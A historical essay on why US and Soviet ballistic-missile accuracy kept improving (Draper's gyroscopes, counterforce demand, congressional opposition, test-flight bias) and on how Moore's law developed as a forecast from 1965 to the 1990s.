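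Floating the cylinder took its weight off the bearings, which removed most of their friction. It also damped vibration and evened out the temperature. Other sources of stray torque then became important. Acceleration could shift the wheel slightly along its axle and unbalance the cylinder, so the laboratory developed ball bearings that held the wheel more firmly. The metal parts also changed shape with time, temperature and pressure. Draper's engineers began with Invar, a heavy steel alloy, moved on to aluminium and eventually chose beryllium, which is light and nearly as strong as steel. But beryllium was hard to machine and its dust was dangerous, so the laboratory had to develop safety standards for handling it.

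The liquid could also react with the sealants and give off gas, and the bubbles made the instrument sensitive to heat and acceleration. It had the right density at only one temperature, so the whole device needed very precise temperature control.

This looks very much like the search that Nelson and Winter described. MacKenzie treats the floated gyroscope as the model for the highly accurate instruments that followed, much like one of Kuhn's paradigms. Duffy recalls that Draper, its inventor, never became comfortable with bearings in which the wheel spins on a film of gas, because he thought that starting and stopping would wear them out, but his own laboratory used them anyway in its best instruments.

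Drift rates published in 1975 imply that gyroscopes had improved by a factor of about 100,000 since the 1940s, at least a hundred times the improvement that the 1947 estimate had called for. The endpoint was the guidance unit of the MX missile, a beryllium sphere floating in liquid inside a shell. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Advanced Inertial Reference Sphere* (1997) puts its drift at less than 0.000015 degrees an hour, or one full turn in about 2,700 years.

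Such precision mattered mainly while the missile waited in its silo, because it let the sphere keep its alignment without an outside reference. Even a full day of uncorrected drift would cause a miss of only about 40 metres. The precision was almost useless in flight, since by the arithmetic above, drift during a five-minute burn would move the impact point by less than ten centimetres. Nuclear Weapon Archive estimates that guidance accounted for about 1 per cent of the missile's remaining inaccuracy, so guidance was no longer the reverse salient and better gyroscopes would not have made the MX noticeably more accurate.

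Hughes's concept of a reverse salient applies only when people agree on how a technology should improve. A drift of a hundredth of a degree an hour was a serious weakness in a missile meant to destroy silos, but it satisfied most buyers of aircraft navigation systems. The concept therefore explains how Draper's engineers chose their next problem once somebody had decided that missiles should be more accurate.

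### Engineering people as well as instruments

Draper also tried to persuade the people whose support he needed. MacKenzie calls this "heterogeneous engineering", a term from the sociologist John Law for building a technology by assembling people, money and organizations along with physical parts.

Draper had a talent for convincing sponsors. According to Duffy, he once persuaded Jay Stratton, a future president of MIT, that aircraft instruments were inadequate by putting his own plane into stalls and spins over Boston's outer harbour with Stratton aboard. When von Neumann's committee asked for a CEP of five miles, Draper said he could foresee much better accuracy. He then talked Convair into paying for a study of inertial guidance for Atlas, based on smaller components that his laboratory was still developing.

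Draper had also trained some of his customers. At MIT he had set up a programme in which Air Force and Navy officers studied instruments and fire control, the aiming of guns from moving ships and aircraft. One of them, Benjamin Blasingame, took a doctorate in 1950 with a dissertation on automatic navigation. In 1955 the Air Force division in charge of Atlas took over sponsorship of Draper's study. Blasingame was the division's guidance expert and, according to the Force India extract, undoubtedly influenced the decision. MacKenzie found that an informal network of officers and specialists, known as the "guidance mafia", went on promoting inertial guidance and greater accuracy. In 1963 an Air Force general wrote that nobody had dominated a field of engineering as clearly as Draper had dominated guidance. Draper (2023), the company descended from his laboratory, reprints the tribute in its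 history.

Officers who had studied inertial guidance for three years were likely to believe in it, but they were also among the few people in the Air Force who could judge it, so their support need not imply a conspiracy. These officers gave the laboratory a sympathetic hearing before its instruments were good enough to win support on performance alone.

The instruments also depended on skilled craftsmen. Duffy writes that Draper spent countless hours with the craftsmen who assembled the bearings, and that he knew the names of nearly all the technicians in the laboratory. This comes from an admiring memoir, but what happened to the MX guidance unit suggests that the craftsmen's skill was real and hard to pass on. The unit had 19,000 parts. Its three accelerometers each cost \$300,000 in 1989 and took six months to make. The laboratory handed the design to the manufacturer Northrop in 1975.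 By July 1987, Northrop had delivered only a few units, and MX missiles were accumulating in their silos with no guidance system. All 50 missiles had one by December 1988.

### The Air Force and counterforce

The trend also depended on demand for accuracy, which came mainly from the Air Force because of its interest in counterforce, the targeting of an enemy's weapons. Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, argues from declassified documents that American war plans had aimed mainly at military targets since the early 1950s, even while officials publicly spoke of retaliating against cities.

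Early Soviet missiles stood unprotected on the surface, where a fairly inaccurate weapon could destroy them. The Soviet Union then put its missiles into silos and strengthened the silos. Leitenberg notes that a missile able to destroy a silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch would probably fail against one built for 2,000. The Air Force therefore needed better accuracy just to remain able to destroy Soviet missiles. Before the targeting reforms of the 1970s, its plans could assign six to ten warheads to a single hardened target to make up for their inaccuracy.

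Multiple warheads increased the need for accuracy because the Air Force had to aim smaller warheads better. The Minuteman III carried three warheads that could strike separate targets, but each had a yield of only 170 kilotons. Applying the formula for CEP to the Congressional Budget Office's example gives such a warhead, with a CEP of 900 feet, about one chance in four of destroying a silo built to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch.

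Political support for this work was less steady than the curve suggests. In 1969 the government cancelled the Air Force programme that was developing the floating sphere, which an engineer at Draper's laboratory had conceived in the late 1950s. Supporters revived the sphere as a "missile position measurement system", a device for checking other guidance systems, and in 1976 they flew it on a Minuteman III alongside the missile's regular guidance. The technology survived because people in the laboratory and the Air Force found another reason to pay for it, which supports MacKenzie's view that organizations kept the trend going.

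### The Navy's different choice

The Navy's first submarine-launched missile, Polaris, was inaccurate, but an enemy could not easily find the submarines that carried it. The Navy argued that a force able to survive any attack and then destroy cities was enough to deter a war. This argument suited Polaris and set the Navy apart from the Air Force.

Aiming a missile from a submarine is difficult because the crew does not know the submarine's exact position or heading at launch. One remedy is stellar-inertial guidance, in which the missile sights a star during flight to correct these errors. Engineers at the manufacturer Kearfott proposed such a system for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, and a group of Navy planners wanted a missile that could attack military targets. The Special Projects Office, which ran the programme, resisted, and the system was dropped.

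*Inventing Accuracy* gives several reasons why the office resisted star sighting. The technique made the missile more complicated and might have made it less reliable. It also cut across the division of work between the office's guidance and navigation branches. Above all, it could have turned a weapon of retaliation into one that threatened Soviet silos. The first reason would have worried any cautious engineer, so the resistance does not prove that strategy was decisive. But unlike the Air Force, the Navy at that time did not accept great complexity in return for accuracy.

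The Navy later adopted star sighting for a different purpose. Its next missile, the Trident I, had a much longer range, which gave submarines more ocean to hide in. Guidance errors grow with distance, so the Navy needed star sightings to maintain accuracy at the longer range.

### The policy shift of the 1970s

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit the number of their missiles but left their quality largely unrestricted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, made their support conditional on "vigorous research and development". According to Leitenberg, the secretary of defense was asking Congress for new or accelerated weapons programmes within a week of the signing, including improved missile warheads.

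In January 1974, President Nixon signed a new nuclear targeting policy that called for smaller and more selective attack options. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger defended it in Congress. He acknowledged that the armed forces had always targeted military sites, so the policy mostly changed which options were available and what the government was willing to say openly. It also gave accuracy a public justification. Schlesinger recommended more research on accuracy, whether the goal was to limit civilian deaths with small, precise weapons or to destroy silos more efficiently. He added that the United States needed accuracy more than the Soviet Union did because American missiles carried smaller payloads.

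The technology predated the policy. Leitenberg credits Schlesinger with starting the MX, while Nuclear Weapon Archive dates its development to February 1972, more than a year before he took office. The floating sphere was much older on either account. Schlesinger's support helped create the expectation that the services, including the Navy, would deliver what the laboratory could do. Under pressure from the Defense Department, the Navy began a programme to improve its missiles' accuracy, and the Trident II had to meet a demanding accuracy requirement.

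Forecasts of Soviet progress strengthened the case. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office calculated that Soviet missiles with a CEP of 1,200 to 1,500 feet could destroy 40 to 60 per cent of American land-based missiles. A new generation of Soviet missiles might achieve a CEP of 600 feet by the mid-to-late 1980s, which would raise the figure to more than 90 per cent. Supporters of the MX wanted the United States to be able to strike back at Soviet silos. Opponents warned that Soviet leaders could not distinguish such a force from one built to strike first, and might build more weapons or even attack early in a crisis.

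Congress still had a choice. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a force designed only to retaliate against cities, with neither the MX nor the Trident II, would cost \$111.2 billion from 1979 to 2000. The MX would add \$25.2 billion, and the Trident II with extra submarines would add \$28.7 billion. These sums covered whole weapon systems, so only part of the money was for accuracy. Congress eventually paid for both missiles. While the Trident II decision was still pending, Norris pointed out in *The Trident II Missile* that the missile would allow American submarines to threaten Soviet silos for the first time.

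## Whether missile accuracy had to keep improving

By the late 1980s American missiles were far more accurate than the first designers had thought necessary. Most other engineers who worked with the same kinds of gyroscope did not push for greater accuracy, which suggests that the technology did not lead there by itself.

### Gyroscopes for aircraft

MacKenzie identified at least eight other American groups that built inertial instruments during the three decades that Draper's laboratory pursued accuracy. Most set a threshold, such as a gyroscope drift of 0.01 degrees an hour, and after reaching it worked on reliability, weight and cost. Drift of that size causes an error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight in an aircraft's measured position, and airlines would accept twice that.

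The laser gyroscope, whose history MacKenzie tells in *Knowing Machines*, shows where these priorities led. It has no spinning wheel. Two laser beams travel in opposite directions round a closed path, and when the device turns, one beam has slightly farther to go than the other. This gives the beams slightly different frequencies, and where they overlap the light pulses at a rate

$$\Delta f = \frac{4A}{\lambda P}\,\Omega$$

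Here $A$ is the area inside the path, $P$ is the path's length, $\lambda$ is the light's wavelength and $\Omega$ is the rotation rate. Counting the pulses therefore measures the rotation.

Engineers at Sperry Rand got the first laser gyroscope to work in January 1963. It was a metre square and could not detect rotation slower than 20 degrees a minute, about 120,000 times the drift that aircraft navigation allowed. The main obstacle was "lock-in". At low rates of rotation, light scattered by imperfect mirrors pulled the two laser beams to the same frequency, and the output pulses stopped. Joseph Killpatrick at Honeywell overcame this by shaking the whole device, varying the motion randomly so that the small remaining errors did not add up. In 1966 his team expected to reduce drift to 0.01 degrees an hour within a year, but it took them until 1974.

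Honeywell sold the laser gyroscope mainly on grounds other than accuracy. Boeing's engineers wanted it for the 757 and 767 because it started quickly, produced digital output and was expected to break down less often. By 1990 Honeywell had perhaps 90 per cent of the world market for inertial navigation in civil aircraft. Draper thought the laser gyroscope was a diversion from the pursuit of ultimate accuracy, and for missiles he had a point. In 1984 Honeywell received \$60.9 million and Litton \$74.8 million to develop laser guidance for a small intercontinental missile. The missile needed a drift of between 0.0001 and 0.00001 degrees an hour, and quantum effects were thought to make even 0.0001 hard to reach in a device of practical size. The Air Force chose to modify the mechanical guidance of the MX instead.

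Expectations did affect which type of gyroscope succeeded. After Honeywell's successful laser gyroscope tests in 1975, nearly every competitor moved its development money from mechanical designs to laser ones, because each feared being left without a product. Kearfott dropped a promising mechanical design for this reason. By the end of the 1980s, laser systems looked clearly better for aircraft, and nobody would pay to find out whether mechanical ones could have caught up.

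So gyroscopes do not automatically become ever more accurate. But airlines do not need the accuracy required to destroy missile silos, so the comparison fits equally well with the view that customers got the accuracy they paid for.

### Soviet missiles

The Soviet Union is a closer comparison, since it had silos to aim at and a large missile industry. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reconstructs the performance of Soviet missiles from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry.

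| Missile | In service from | Yield of each warhead (versions with several warheads) | CEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-36M | 1974 | 0.4 or 1 megaton | 700 m |
| R-36MUTTH | 1979 | 0.5 megatons | 370 m |
| R-36M2 | 1988 | 0.8 megatons | 220 m |

These figures are evidence against the view that one American laboratory and its supporters in the Air Force explain the trend. The Soviet error halved about every eight years, faster than the American error fell between 1970 and the late 1980s. But the Soviet Union was far behind, and its best missile of 1988 was only a little more accurate than the first Minuteman III of 1970. The two countries also watched each other closely, so they are not independent cases.

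Soviet designers could partly make up for poor accuracy with bigger bombs, because their missiles were larger. About 30 R-36Ms carried a single 20-megaton warhead. By the cube-root rule, such a warhead can destroy a silo from nearly five times as far away as the Minuteman III's 170-kiloton warhead, which more than compensates for a CEP 2.6 times as large. Splitting the payload removes most of this advantage, because a 0.4-megaton warhead can destroy a silo from only a third farther away than the Minuteman's. Once the Soviet Union chose to put several warheads on each missile, it had a much stronger reason to improve accuracy. Podvig reports that accuracy was a main goal of the upgrade that entered service in 1979.

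Podvig nevertheless concludes that accuracy was not a high priority. Soviet engineers were developing a warhead that could steer itself during its descent, and the Kataev papers list a CEP of 80 to 130 metres for a version of the R-36M2 with such warheads, which would have matched the MX. The Soviet government considered deploying guided warheads in the late 1970s but never did. It put much more effort into mobile missiles, early warning and electronics that could survive a nuclear attack. Podvig thinks a country that wanted to be able to destroy American silos would hardly have given up the guided warhead. Technical problems could also have stopped it, but the greater effort on other programmes supports his reading.

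American analysts saw a much more threatening trend. They estimated that the Soviet missiles of 1979 had a CEP of 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners themselves estimated 350 to 400. In a 1977 intelligence estimate, they wrote that Soviet programmes had grown at a fairly steady pace for two decades and that they expected this to continue. By 1981 they forecast that the Soviet Union would be able to destroy about 90 per cent of the Minuteman silos by the mid-1980s. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union did not reach the capability American intelligence had reported a decade earlier until 1991, and then only barely.

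A mistaken forecast of Soviet accuracy strengthened the case for the MX and Trident II missiles, and so helped to keep American accuracy improving. This case resembles Merton's bank more than the supercomputer industry does, because the belief was false and had large effects.

### How test flights establish accuracy

Even the Soviet planners' own accuracy figures involved a guess, because they tested their missiles over about 6,300 kilometres but American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away. American planners faced the same problem with their tests over the Pacific.

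An article in The New York Review of Books in November 1980 argued that this made the published accuracies worthless for planning a first strike. The problem was bias, the distance between the target and the centre of the area where the warheads land. If $\sigma$ is the scatter of the warheads in each direction and $b$ is the bias, the average squared miss is

$$\overline{r^2} = 2\sigma^2 + b^2$$

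Better instruments reduce the scatter, $\sigma$, but a missile with very little scatter can still miss because of bias. A bias as large as the CEP would cut the share of warheads landing within that distance of the target from 50 per cent to about 31 per cent. Bias is also worse than scatter for someone planning to attack a thousand silos at once, because random misses average out, whereas an unknown error in the model of gravity may affect a large part of the attack in the same way.

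Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised several presidents, told the magazine that engineers removed bias by adjusting the guidance after each test until the missiles landed on target. A new missile or a slightly different route brought a new bias that nobody had ever calculated in advance. The article cited an estimate that a 180-knot jet stream would push a descending warhead 1,065 feet off course, while strategists were assuming misses of 600 feet. An Air Force colonel replied that gravity and the atmosphere were unimportant "if we have done our homework right".

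James Schlesinger, who as secretary of defense was asking Congress to pay for more accuracy, largely agreed with the critics. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 1974 that neither side could ever be confident of a successful first strike, because nobody would know "what the actual accuracy would be like in a real world context". His wish to convince senators that better missiles would not threaten Soviet deterrence gave him a motive for saying so, but the argument is sound, though limited. Satellite measurements of gravity must have reduced the likely bias, but they could not reveal every error that a flight over the real route would.

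The published CEPs also left out missiles that did not work. The article quotes a memoir by the Pentagon official Ernest Fitzgerald, in which a general admits in January 1967 that about 40 per cent of the new Minuteman II missiles were out of action. Their guidance systems had failed.

MacKenzie found that people who supported the missile programmes and used the accuracy figures without having produced them doubted the figures least. Those who worked closely on guidance and testing knew how many assumptions went into a CEP, and opponents of the missiles had reason to look for weak ones. He called this dip in doubt between insiders and opponents the "certainty trough".

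If engineers can improve and confirm missile accuracy only through test flights, limiting those flights would slow improvement. It would do much less harm to deterrence, because a missile aimed at a city can miss by a mile and still devastate it. Early in Nixon's presidency, 104 House members sponsored resolutions for a moratorium on testing multiple warheads, according to the press report *Hearing on MIRV Slated*. One of them, Jeffery Cohelan, pointed out that the secretary of defense had praised the new Poseidon warheads for their effect on hardened targets, and that the Soviet Union was bound to notice. Nixon rejected the moratorium. President Carter's 1977 arms control proposal included a yearly limit on missile tests, but the Soviet government rejected the whole proposal.

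A limit on missile flight tests would have been fairly easy to check. American intelligence noticed when the Soviet Union began testing its upgraded missiles in October 1977, even though it then misjudged how accurately they flew. A treaty could therefore have limited the number of flights much more easily than the missiles' accuracy. The military objected that crews also needed tests to check whether old missiles still worked, so any limit would have had to allow some. A few firings a year might have been enough for those checks but too few to perfect a new guidance system.

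### Opposition in Congress

Edward Brooke, a Republican senator from Massachusetts, tried for years to stop the United States from developing warheads that could destroy missile silos. In October 1969 Congress released testimony in which an Air Force general described a programme to build a "hard target killer". Brooke wrote to Nixon, who answered in December that no such programme existed. That same month the Pentagon told the Air Force to postpone work on a more powerful warhead until the outcome of the arms talks was clear. The White House's *Brooke Letter* file (1972) contains these letters and orders. According to Brooke, the Senate Armed Services Committee also restricted a warhead research programme to yields and accuracies too low for attacking silos. In 1971 the Pentagon opposed two amendments that would have given it extra money to develop silo-destroying weapons, arguing that they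 might tempt the Soviet Union to strike first.

This restraint was partly rhetorical. Nixon added in his letter to Brooke that research on getting warheads past defences could also make them more accurate and more powerful, and that he intended to continue it. The Air Force meanwhile kept improving the Minuteman's guidance.

In the summer of 1972, after the first arms agreements, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked Congress for \$20 million for improved warheads without telling the White House. Brooke wrote to Nixon again. The White House stalled because Brooke was about to give the keynote speech at the Republican convention. One adviser recommended that the issue be "fuzzed up enough to deprive him of an issue". A draft reply included a promise that there would be no programmes "of a first strike character". The White House aide Richard Kennedy sent the final wording to the Pentagon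 on 30 August with that phrase omitted (Kennedy 1972, *Senator Brooke's Letter*).

In June 1974 Thomas McIntyre, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, forced a vote on an amendment to halt money for counterforce research unless the arms talks failed. It lost by 37 votes to 49, according to Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 825* (1974), so seven senators could have reversed the result by changing sides. On the same day, according to Voteview, the Senate voted 76 to 10 against a substitute that would have let the research continue until the talks produced an agreement. The substitute presumably satisfied neither side. A year later Edward Kennedy proposed cutting the money for 50 Minuteman III test missiles, which would have left the Air Force fewer missiles with which to test the missile's accuracy. His proposal lost by 27 votes to 56, according to Voteview.

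Opponents later had more success limiting the number of missiles than their accuracy. The Air Force planned to put 200 MX missiles in a basing system that could survive an attack, but Zwart (2012) describes how, after a struggle with Congress, it ended up with 50 in existing, vulnerable silos. *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the Senate also nearly cancelled the small intercontinental missile at the end of 1987. These disputes did not make the remaining missiles less accurate. Congress could count missiles and cut them from a budget, but accuracy was harder to cut because it improved through software, new components and research that also had other uses.

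### Military demand

These defeats suggest a simpler explanation of the trend. The armed forces wanted to destroy Soviet silos and paid engineers to make missiles accurate enough to do it. On this view, people came to expect better accuracy because the military kept buying it.

The evidence for this is strong. The White House staff paper on Brooke's letter says that, whatever reasons officials gave in public, the main purpose of the new warheads was to destroy silos. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted the warheads because the war plan gave Soviet silos first priority under all circumstances. The demand also kept returning because, as Leitenberg points out, hardened silos could cancel a capability the Air Force already had.

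MacKenzie found that guidance engineers had only limited power to shape demand. Draper had allies in the Air Force, but the Air Force had its own reasons for wanting accuracy. The Navy did not want star sighting for Poseidon, and those promoting the technique could not force the Navy to adopt it. Engineers at Honeywell and Litton made what airlines would buy. Draper's circle therefore did not create the trend toward greater accuracy by believing in it.

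The military's demand was less settled than "the military wanted it" suggests. In a passage that Ned Beauman (2020) reproduces in *from Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie compares nuclear politics to office politics and warns against "macropolitical determinism" as well as technological determinism. The quarrel over the warheads supports his view. In 1972 the Pentagon asked for money for a purpose it had opposed in 1971, and the secretary of defense went behind the president's back to do it.

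Expectations also contributed to the demand for accuracy. Pentagon officials argued that the Soviet Union would probably become able to destroy the Minuteman force and that the United States needed a matching capability. White House staff wrote in a paper that this made no military sense, since the remedy for vulnerable missiles was to protect them. But they also saw "a large measure of inevitability" in both sides' acquiring counterforce weapons, and listed small improvements in American accuracy among the causes.

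The paper opposed the larger warheads but accepted the accuracy programme as already under way. By its own figures, if the Air Force gave all 1,000 Minuteman missiles three of the existing 170-kiloton warheads each and a CEP of 450 feet, an attack would leave 115 of 1,600 Soviet missile silos intact. Warheads of 500 kilotons would reduce the number to 35. The White House was therefore arguing over another 80 silos, or 5 per cent of the total, while it treated the accuracy that endangered most of the others as settled.

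This is good evidence for MacKenzie's claim that people who disliked the trend helped it continue by thinking it inevitable. But it is only one paper, and its author may have judged the Pentagon's determination correctly. Brooke and McIntyre did not think the trend was inevitable, and they lost anyway. Demand was probably the main cause of the improvement. Belief that accuracy would keep improving raised that demand, through exaggerated forecasts of Soviet progress, and weakened resistance inside the government.

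### Accuracy since 1990

CEP fell much more slowly after the Cold War ended. If the error, about 100 metres in the late 1980s, had kept halving every six to nine years, it would have been between 5 and 14 metres by 2013. The best American figure that year was 91 metres, for the Trident II, which had entered service in 1990. In 2005 the Air Force retired the MX, its most accurate land-based missile, and kept the older Minuteman III. It also replaced the Minuteman's guidance electronics, mainly because the parts were ageing.

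Physical limits partly explain the slowdown. Guidance caused only a tiny part of the MX's remaining error, and a warhead that cannot steer during its descent cannot correct for the effects of the atmosphere. Steerable warheads could have improved accuracy further, as the Soviet project suggests. But a warhead with an error of 100 metres could already destroy most silos, and after 1991 the United States had less reason to pay for greater accuracy.

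The ability to destroy silos kept improving by other means. A warhead that comes in slightly too high flies over a silo and explodes beyond it. The Navy has fitted Trident warheads with a fuze that measures the warhead's height before it re-enters the atmosphere, estimates the overshoot and detonates the warhead earlier, above the silo. In a 2017 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated that this roughly tripled the killing power of the American ballistic missile force without making the missiles more accurate.

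In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated the chance that a single warhead would destroy a silo built to withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. Between 1985 and 2017, that chance rose from 54 to 74 per cent for land-based missiles and from 9 to 80 per cent for submarine-launched missiles. Much of the submarine-launched increase came from the Trident II, which Congress had approved during the Cold War. The fuze came later and fits the demand explanation well, because the Navy kept buying the ability to destroy silos after CEP had largely stopped falling.

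The Air Force is now developing the Sentinel to replace the Minuteman III. Its case for the new missile rests largely on the age of the old one and its silos. In 2024 the Pentagon put the cost at about \$141 billion, 81 per cent more than planned, and decided to go ahead.

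## Moore's law as a forecast, 1965 to 1991

Many firms competed to make microchips, and anyone could buy them, whereas only governments bought intercontinental missiles. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of components on a chip, goes back to a magazine article, *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965). Gordon Moore was then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian firm that made integrated circuits, pieces of silicon that carry many transistors and other components. He predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years and reach about 65,000 in 1975. His forecast concerned the kind of chip on which each component cost the least to make.

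### Why there is a cheapest chip

A simple chip cost nearly the same to make however many components it carried, so each added component spread the cost more thinly. But each one was also another place where a flaw could ruin the whole chip. Suppose that a chip costs $C$ to make and that each of its $n$ components has a small chance $d$ of being faulty. The cost per component, counting only chips that work, is

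$$c(n) = \frac{C}{n\,(1-d)^n}$$

If a chip has $n$ components and a fraction $d$ of components are faulty, adding one more spreads the chip's cost over a fraction $1/n$ more components but spoils a fraction $d$ of the chips that would otherwise have worked. The two effects balance when $n = 1/d$, where the cost per component is lowest. If one component in 50 is faulty, the best number is about 50 components per chip, and a little over a third of the chips work. Halving the fault rate raises the best number to 100 and halves the cost per component.

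This simplifies Moore's reasoning, but it shows why the number of components per chip that gives the lowest cost per component changes over time. Engineers could lower the fault rate by manufacturing more cleanly, or by making components smaller so that each was less likely to contain a defect. Moore put the lowest-cost number at about ten in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with the cost per component falling to a tenth of its 1965 level.

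Moore saw no physical obstacle. With the line widths that manufacturers already used, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch. Firms could raise the share of working chips as far as it was profitable to do so. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. The trend would therefore continue only if firms made that effort, and the article gave no reason why anyone would do so at the rate needed for a doubling every year.

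The yearly rate came from a separate argument. According to the Computer History Museum's *"Moore's Law" Predicts the Future of Integrated Circuits*, Moore had drawn a line through five points for 1959 to 1964 in an internal paper at Fairchild. The published line ran from a single transistor in 1959 to a chip of about 60 components in 1965. That is close to six doublings in six years, and ten more by 1975 give $64 \times 2^{10} = 65{,}536$. The cost estimates imply a slower rate, since going from 50 components to 1,000 in five years means doubling every 14 months. At that rate, the cheapest chip in 1975 would have had only about 20,000 components. Ilkka Tuomi (2002), in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, points out that Moore moved from one argument to the other by treating existing chips as if they were the cheapest possible.

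Moore also had a commercial interest in the forecast. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), he recalled that the military was then the main buyer of integrated circuits, because they cost more than the same circuit built from separate parts. Sceptics pointed out that only 10 to 20 per cent of transistors worked. Even at 20 per cent, the chance that all eight transistors on a chip work is $0.2^8$, or less than three in a million. By 1965, however, Moore could report that ordinary integrated circuits had about the same yield as single transistors. He wanted customers to understand that chips would become the cheap option, and he did not expect the numbers to be precise.

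### The revision of 1975

Ten years later Moore was at Intel, which he and Robert Noyce had founded in 1968. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) reported that complexity had roughly doubled every year, as predicted. Since 1959 chip area had grown about 20 times, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser, which together account for a factor of 640. Annual doubling required a total increase of about 65,000 times, and Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Much of this gain came from eliminating wasted space between components.

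Moore thought the gains from cleverer design would soon run out. In a new type of memory chip, the charge-coupled device (CCD), the components already lay side by side, and he thought better packing could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

The two-year figure came partly from rounding. Over sixteen years, chip size and finer lines had raised the component count by a factor of 640, or 9.3 doublings, and cleverness had raised it by a factor of 100, or 6.6 doublings. Without cleverness, the count would double about every 21 months. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) said that size and finer lines had contributed about 60 per cent of the progress, but that he hadn't trusted the data that far and had called it half. Half as many doublings over the same period gives one every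 two years.

The revision cuts the growth forecast over a decade from a factor of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ to a factor of $2^5 = 32$. A third version, which became popular in the 1980s, gives a figure between the two.

| Version | What doubles | Doubling time | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore, 1965 | components on the chip with the lowest cost per component | 1 year | 1,024-fold |
| Moore, 1975 | components on the most complex chip | 2 years, by about 1980 | 32-fold |
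| Popular version, from the 1980s | transistors on a chip, later also processing power | 18 months | about 100-fold |

Moore allowed five years for the slowdown because he knew that Intel was working on larger CCD memories, which would keep the old rate going for a while. "I knew too much," he wrote later. The chips' packaging gave off alpha particles, radiation that could erase stored bits. CCDs were especially sensitive to it, and Intel never sold the larger ones. Growth slowed to about a doubling every two years, as Moore had predicted, but it did so immediately.

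Both forecasts relied on products that Moore's employer had not yet released, so in forecasting the industry he was partly reporting his own firm's plans. The last point on the 1965 line, for example, was a chip still in Fairchild's laboratory.

### The forecast inside Fairchild and Intel

Fairchild was betting on falling costs before Moore published anything about doubling. Tuomi reports that in the early 1960s Noyce promised to sell integrated circuits for much less than they then cost to make, because he expected the cost to drop quickly. Fairchild would have lost money if the cost had not dropped, but the low prices could help make his expectation come true. They brought in customers, whose orders paid for larger-scale production. This gave engineers the experience and money to make chips more cheaply.

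Moore's cost curves left out the work of designing chips. He dealt with it in a few sentences of the 1965 article, suggesting that firms could spread the cost over many identical chips or find more flexible ways to design them. Design soon caused trouble. Moore later remembered discussions about how to handle several hundred new types of chip every week, in volumes of perhaps 10 to 100 each, which were too small to spread the cost of a complicated design. He wrote in 1979 that between 1965 and 1968 the industry had been unable to make products as complex as its factories allowed, and his graphs have no points for those years.

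Intel got around the problem by choosing different products. A memory chip repeats one simple cell thousands of times, so it is easy to design, and every computer needs memory. A microprocessor is harder to design, but one design can serve thousands of purposes because the customer writes the programs. The main idea of Noyce's one-page business plan for Intel was to make complex chips that could sell in large volumes. Tuomi finds the core of that plan in Moore's 1965 article. If he is right, the cost reasoning guided the company's strategy from the start.

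There is much less evidence that anyone used the rate of doubling as a target in those years. Decades later, Moore told an interviewer that he didn't think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 figures. In *Moore's Law at 40* he wrote that the industry did not analyse its pace at first, and only gradually recognized a pattern and deliberately tried to continue it.

Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, gave Moore's law its name and took Moore's latest plots with him on visits to electronics companies, universities and the military. According to Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, people commonly assumed that transistors would work less well as they shrank, and Mead showed that they would work better. He therefore gave his audiences a physical reason to believe in the curve he showed them.

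### How rivals came to keep the same pace

Competition forced chip makers to keep up with Moore's law whether or not they believed in it. Moore compared the business to selling land, because finished silicon had sold for about a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had worked in the industry. A firm whose rivals put twice as many components on each acre therefore had to charge twice as much per component as they did or accept half the revenue per acre. New manufacturing processes arrived about every three years and each doubled component density, so missing even one was dangerous.

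Trying to go faster was risky too. When American firms developed the 64-kilobit memory chip around 1980, many of them used new techniques meant for the following generation, which caused delays. Japanese firms enlarged the designs of their existing 16-kilobit chips and reached the market in volume well before most of the Americans. They had caught up technically with the help of a government research programme from 1976 to 1979. By 1983 they held about three-quarters of the world market for this kind of memory.

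When the makers were nearly all American, a technical problem that held up most of them could have postponed a whole generation of chips. Once firms in several countries made chips, those in one country could take customers from those delayed in another. Firms lost out if they moved too slowly or attempted too much, much as in supercomputers. But this is weaker evidence for self-fulfilling belief than it appears, because each firm had to expect its rivals to have the next generation ready soon, whether or not any of them knew of Moore's law.

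### Whether the trend lay in the materials

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the case for inevitability in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009), an essay on his blog The Technium, and again in his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). He argued that if belief were enough, jet engines, steel alloys and corn hybrids would improve like chips, because investors would gladly believe in them too. He also argued that such curves begin before anyone notices them. The density of magnetic storage was already growing exponentially in 1956, long before anyone called that growth a law. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traced the calculations per second available for \$1,000 as far back as 1900, through mechanical calculators, relays and vacuum tubes.

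Kelly argues that technologies improve exponentially when making them smaller makes them better. A smaller transistor is faster and cheaper and uses less power, whereas a larger aircraft needs more fuel. This explanation is convincing for chips but less so as a general rule. Kelly used it to explain why solar panels and batteries improved only linearly, but Bits&Chips now lists both among the technologies whose costs have fallen along a regular curve.

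His point about jet engines shows that belief can't sustain every trend, but MacKenzie never claimed it could. The early start of the curves is a better argument, because chips went through six doublings before Moore published his forecast, and the forecast cannot have caused those. The next thirteen may still have depended on it, or on people's effort.

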